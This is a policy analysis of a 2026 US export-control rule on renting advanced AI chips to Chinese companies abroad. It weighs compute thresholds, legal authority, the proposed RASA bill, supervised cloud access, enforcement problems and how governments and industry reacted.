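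It still leaves room for a serious training run. DeepSeek reported that the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same speed on this kind of arithmetic. On 760 chips, that gives:

2,788,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours, or about five months

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months, so a Chinese company willing to wait longer could train a similar model on rented chips without anyone needing a license. This comparison slightly understates the time needed, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek-V3 was also unusually cheap to train for its quality. Training Llama 3.1 405B on the same 760 chips would take about four years. The threshold therefore rules out training the largest models in a reasonable time, but it permits models that were near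 the frontier two years ago.

The threshold limits capacity at any one time, not total use. A customer could keep 760 H100s indefinitely, which is enough for a little over two DeepSeek-V3 runs a year, and could also rent from several companies. To prevent a single operator from splitting up a large cluster, BIS added together the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten unconnected data centers with 700 H100s each would apparently stay below the threshold, even if the same Chinese customer rented capacity in all of them. They would be of little use for one big training run but quite good for experiments or for serving users.

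It is less clear how to count several small customers in one building. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power provided to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. A general-purpose cloud could serve a great many Chinese start-ups without a license if the threshold applies to each customer separately, but could exceed it with a few dozen modest accounts if it applies to all of them together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the threshold and how capacity is added up to be important subjects for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

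### Regulating rentals without RASA

BIS could issue the rule under existing law because the license requirement applies to the chip. ECRA already covers a shipment from California to Malaysia, and BIS has long made licenses depend on how the buyer will use an item. Renting chips to a Chinese company is now one of those uses. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the requirement for chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies.

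*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also cited ECRA to skip the usual notice and comment period. The statute also exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a data center operator that thinks BIS went too far would struggle to challenge the decision in court.

Chips already abroad are a harder case. Nothing is shipped when a Malaysian data center signs a Chinese tenant, so BIS has to rely on its power over in-country transfers, which include putting an item to a new use. Treating a new tenant as a new use is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with BIS's older view that providing cloud services does not transfer the hardware. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows that view but does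 not completely overturn it. RASA would resolve this conflict, because BIS would no longer need to find a transfer.

The legal basis is weakest where a data center was already serving Chinese tenants before the rule, because neither the chips nor their use has changed. These data centers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue above the threshold. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would mainly punish them by cutting off supplies. The threat is serious for a cloud company that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has the chips it needs. Nvidia warned its customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

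### Data centers inside the United States

BIS wrote that § 744.24 covers data centers "wherever located", but the rule very probably does not reach those in the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a data center in Virginia, the EAR does not require a license, whoever rents the chips afterwards. BIS's summary of the rule also refers to "overseas data centers".

Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule therefore leaves out the US clouds that the 2024 proposal covered, although it does cover foreign clouds, which the proposal did not. RASA would let BIS regulate both US and foreign clouds, because its definition of remote access does not require the chip to leave the country.

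Regulators can inspect a US data center, and the courts can order its owner to hand over records. But a Chinese developer that rents chips there gets the same trained model as it would by renting them abroad.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS and some export lawyers appear to disagree about whether rentals before 19 November 2026 were legal, and much of the money at stake depends on the answer.

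The disagreement is probably about what "for" means in the 2023 requirement, which BIS cites to justify the new control. If chips bought to fill a Chinese tenant's order were "for" that tenant, some sellers may have been breaking the law since November 2023, and data centers could be liable for knowingly using the chips.

Cloud companies can make a good argument from the advisory opinions, which BIS never withdrew. The 90-day period also supports their case, since it would be odd to let a data center apply to continue a service that depended on illegal shipments. But the period is not an amnesty for whoever sold the chips.

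## Should governments control access to computing power as well as shipments of chips?

If the United States wants to limit Chinese developers' computing power, it makes little sense to stop selling them chips while letting them rent the same chips in a neighboring country. Whether to block large rentals or allow them under supervision is a harder question, and the answer depends mostly on who owns the data center and how easily Chinese companies could replace the rented capacity.

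### The case for treating a rental like a sale

RASA's supporters base their case on the purpose of the controls. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls are really about AI, and that chips matter because advanced AI needs so much computing power. A rented chip provides that power just as well as an owned one. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsors RASA in the House, told Congress that renting gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). IAPS makes much the same case.

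The fullest case for controlling remote access is a February letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and three co-signatories, including Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Besides Tencent's deal in Japan, the letter cites iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions over human rights, which reportedly used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. It also argues that civilian customers can't be separated from military ones. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had reviewed thousands of the Chinese military's AI-related contracts and found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. This is good evidence that a commercial AI company may end up working for the military, but it doesn't show that those suppliers rented chips abroad or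 that their military work needed large clusters.

A single rental can provide enough computing power to train a large model, which weakens the objection that individual rentals are too small to matter. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are equivalent to about 5,750 H100s, which could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about three weeks and Llama 3.1 405B's in about six months. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that the chips could fine-tune a frontier model but fall orders of magnitude short of training a new one. That is fair for the largest models of 2026. ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani is more than 15 times as large as INF Tech's.

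Tan also describes a strategic argument for waiting. On this view, the United States could cut off rentals quickly if China's AI became more threatening, but only once, and acting early would give up that leverage for a small gain. The claim that it could act only once seems too pessimistic, because Washington has tightened and loosened its chip controls several times since 2022. Waiting also has a drawback, since Tan acknowledges that US leverage is already shrinking as Beijing pushes its technology companies toward domestic chips.

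Comparing remote access with chip sales doesn't always support a ban. For the H200, the November rule matches BIS's policy on sales to China, with case-by-case review under both. For the more powerful B200, the rule is more lenient, because BIS still presumes it will deny sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already criticized Washington in February for sending "mixed signals" by reopening H200 sales while Congress considered limits on the cloud.

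### Supervised rental

A cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access, which nobody can do with a chip after selling it. Renting to a Chinese company therefore looks safer than selling to it, and researchers were developing this idea well before the current bill. In 2023, Hanna Dohmen and colleagues at CSET set out options for US policymakers in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*. Later that year, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for companies that rent out computing power, modeled on the checks banks make.

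Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would set a threshold of computing power that covered frontier training runs but excluded most customers, and would adjust it as technology changed. Above the threshold, providers would verify their customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip purchases, because a regulator could limit the quantity of computing power and suspend access at any time. They also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise switch to providers in countries without them.

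In 2024, Heim and Egan wrote *Governing Through the Cloud* with Tim Fist, one of the CSET authors, and others. The paper proposed a larger role for cloud providers, something like that of a regulator's agent. Providers would also secure AI systems against theft, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules.

Supervision might also help US intelligence. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese developers on US clouds may reveal how advanced their models are. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question.

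The biggest weakness of supervised rental is that cutting off a Chinese developer doesn't recover a model it has already trained and downloaded. Supervision therefore works only if someone notices a worrying training run while it is still going on and has the authority to stop it.

### Foreign-owned data centers

The argument for supervision is much weaker when a foreign company owns the data center. Aolani can measure ByteDance's use and cut it off, just as Oracle can. But before November 2026 Aolani had no general duty to report that use to BIS, and turning ByteDance away would have risked a $2.5 billion expansion. For Washington, Aolani's chips have already been sold and cannot be recalled.

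Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. If that is right, the tenants that most need monitoring will choose the places where US agencies can collect the least intelligence about them.

BIS can partly close this gap by attaching conditions to licenses. It could let a Malaysian data center serve a Chinese tenant if the owner reported monthly usage, allowed inspections and agreed to suspend the tenant on request. The November rule's case-by-case review allows such arrangements, though BIS may still refuse most applications. If an owner broke the conditions, BIS could impose penalties and block future chip shipments, but it could not switch off the chips already installed.

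### Lost sales and Chinese alternatives

The US chip industry has argued for years that broad controls drive customers to foreign suppliers. Its most detailed evidence concerns an earlier measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, told BIS that the rule would push foreign customers to other suppliers, even those with worse technology. It pointed to Alibaba's expansion of its cloud business abroad and a new Huawei data center in Egypt. These examples show that Chinese competitors are growing, but not how many customers moved because of US rules.

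The Diffusion Rule also capped the computing power that most countries could import, but the November rule has no such quotas. The November rule's control on Chinese tenants doesn't affect a Malaysian cloud that serves only Malaysian banks. But if that cloud isn't US-owned, it needs permission to receive any advanced chips, under the license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. The industry's objection is therefore much more convincing against the country licenses than against the control on Chinese tenants.

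For now, dissatisfied data centers have few alternatives. Tan reports that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of domestic AI chips to export. That could change as Chinese production grows. A country that switches to Chinese chips may also adopt Chinese technical standards.

Nvidia argues that access to US computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on US technology. Supporters of controls reply that this access helps Chinese companies catch up with US ones and take their customers. Nvidia's argument has some merit, because moving software written for its chips to other chips takes a lot of work. But Beijing is already making its companies do that work, so cheap rentals are unlikely to keep them dependent for long.

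### Power over software and AI models

RASA raises a different worry, because it would let BIS choose which items to control, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes.

The effects could be largest for AI models. A company that lets customers use its model over the internet supplies software as a service, which the House version of RASA appears to cover. BIS could then require a license before a foreign customer used a US model, even if the model's weights never left the United States.

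The Commerce Department has already come close to controlling access to computing power. In a 2026 letter, it told Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, that the company needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. According to IAPS, the letter relied on controls on military-intelligence users and didn't make clear whether using a model over a network counted as an export. Anthropic shut off access despite this ambiguity.

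IAPS takes this as a reason for Congress to define the power carefully, since the government may otherwise keep stretching rules that don't fit AI models. That is reasonable, but the government could also stretch a statute that covers every online service. Congress could avoid most of the problem by limiting RASA to advanced chips. IAPS lists that option but recommends covering any item on the control list that customers reach through rented infrastructure or managed platforms.

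### What a provider can find out

Any rule about cloud customers depends on what cloud companies know about them. Tan reports that these companies generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, but could do so. *Governing Through the Cloud* argued that even without reading customers' code or data, the companies already have most of the information they need to identify large training runs and estimate how much computing power each one used.

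The estimate is simple arithmetic. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the provider can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the time:

1,000 × 989 trillion × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is an upper limit for 16-bit arithmetic. At the 40 percent efficiency typical of real training runs, the customer would have done about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

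| What BIS might want to know | Can the provider tell? | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power the customer used | Yes, from its own records | The customer may also rent from other providers |
| Whether the customer was training a model or serving users | Often, from how the chips exchange data and how steadily they run | Smaller jobs are harder to tell apart |
| Who ultimately owns the customer | Sometimes | Shell companies and resellers |
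| What the model is for | Rarely | The purpose may not be visible in the code, and can change later |

A developer could split its experiments among several providers so that none of them saw how much computing power it used in total. Only a government that collected reports from many providers could calculate that total, which is one advantage of Egan and Heim's scheme over leaving each provider to check its own customers.

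A tenant's ownership is probably the hardest thing to establish. Tan mentions virtual private networks, which hide where a user is connecting from, but these matter mainly for small accounts. A tenant signing a five-year contract for thousands of chips has to give a company name, but that name may belong to a new company in Singapore with a parent in the Cayman Islands, or to a reseller whose own customers never deal with the data center's owner. The November rule covers indirect access and requires checks on ownership, but the data center's owner still has to rely largely on documents that the tenant provides.

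The rule also has a gap because it tests where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese founder could set up an independent company in Singapore, rent chips and work closely with a laboratory in Shanghai. The rental would count toward the threshold as indirect access if the laboratory used the chips, but the rule would apparently not apply if the Singapore company trained a model itself and then published it.

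### Can BIS enforce it?

Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware. The Megaspeed investigation has led to no public charges since 2024, which shows how slow enforcement can be. Remote access adds to the work, because inspectors can count chips but can't see who is using them. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found server racks with no graphics chips in them. Even if the chips had been there, the officials could not have identified the users by inspecting them.

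BIS could make the job more manageable by concentrating on the largest clusters. Tan suggests reviewing license applications only for clusters big enough to train frontier models, and applying strict identity checks first to companies on the US government's trade blacklist and their affiliates. The November threshold of about 760 H100s is far below that size, and fewer chips will be needed to reach it as they improve. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years. About 83 chips with four times the B200's TPP would reach the threshold, slightly more than the 72 in one of today's racks. A low threshold makes evasion harder, but it may leave BIS reviewing many ordinary customers while a few big tenants account for most of the computing power.

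### Reactions to the November rule

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, called the rule "an important step" and said the most advanced US chips were "simply not for sale" to China.

China's Commerce Ministry objected strongly and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted companies in 2025, China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and both sides later suspended their measures. Tan notes that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which US weapons makers need. Newsday reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard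 Lutnick may have delayed earlier restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Singapore said it didn't condone companies using their links to the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with US officials. Thailand promised closer scrutiny of data centers. Operators were more cautious. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the US data-center company Digital Realty, said the day after the announcement that "it's still an interim rule."

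Malaysia has more at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. He also asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats services to third parties, as The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported. By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The disagreement is serious because the new country license applies mainly to non-American companies, and BIS would find it hard to check on them without Malaysia's help.

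### What could replace the lost rentals?

Chinese companies would need a lot of chips to replace all the computing power they rent abroad. The table uses the lower estimate of these rentals, 670,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's estimates of the chips already in China. ChinaTalk's estimate of rentals is about 50% higher.

| Replacement | Amount needed to replace 670,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
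| Chinese-made chips | 74% more than the 904,000 already in China |
| Smuggled chips | 148% more than the 452,000 already in China |
| Licensed purchases | About 670,000 H200s, compared with 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally so far |
| Rentals below the threshold | About 880 unconnected data centers, each at the limit |

The last option looks the least realistic. Malaysia has 117 approved data-center projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). If each rented Chinese companies the maximum allowed without a license, and none were linked, they would provide about 89,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 percent of the total.

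Chinese factories can't quickly make up the shortfall either. A Tencent cloud executive quoted in the ARI letter called limited chips and computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI. Smuggling is likely to grow, but it would have to grow enormously to do so. The new country licenses also make it riskier where much of it is thought to happen.

Licensed H200s are a more plausible replacement, but Beijing may be the main obstacle. Tan describes Beijing's response to the H200 as lukewarm and reports that it was considering its own limits on chip imports. If Beijing accepted the imports and BIS approved enough sales, the November rule would partly move Chinese computing power from Malaysia to China. The United States would then be even less able to monitor how Chinese companies used the chips, or to cut them off.

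US data centers could meet some of the demand without any new exports. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to use US clouds. These would be the easiest to supervise, but the identity checks proposed in 2024 are still not in force.
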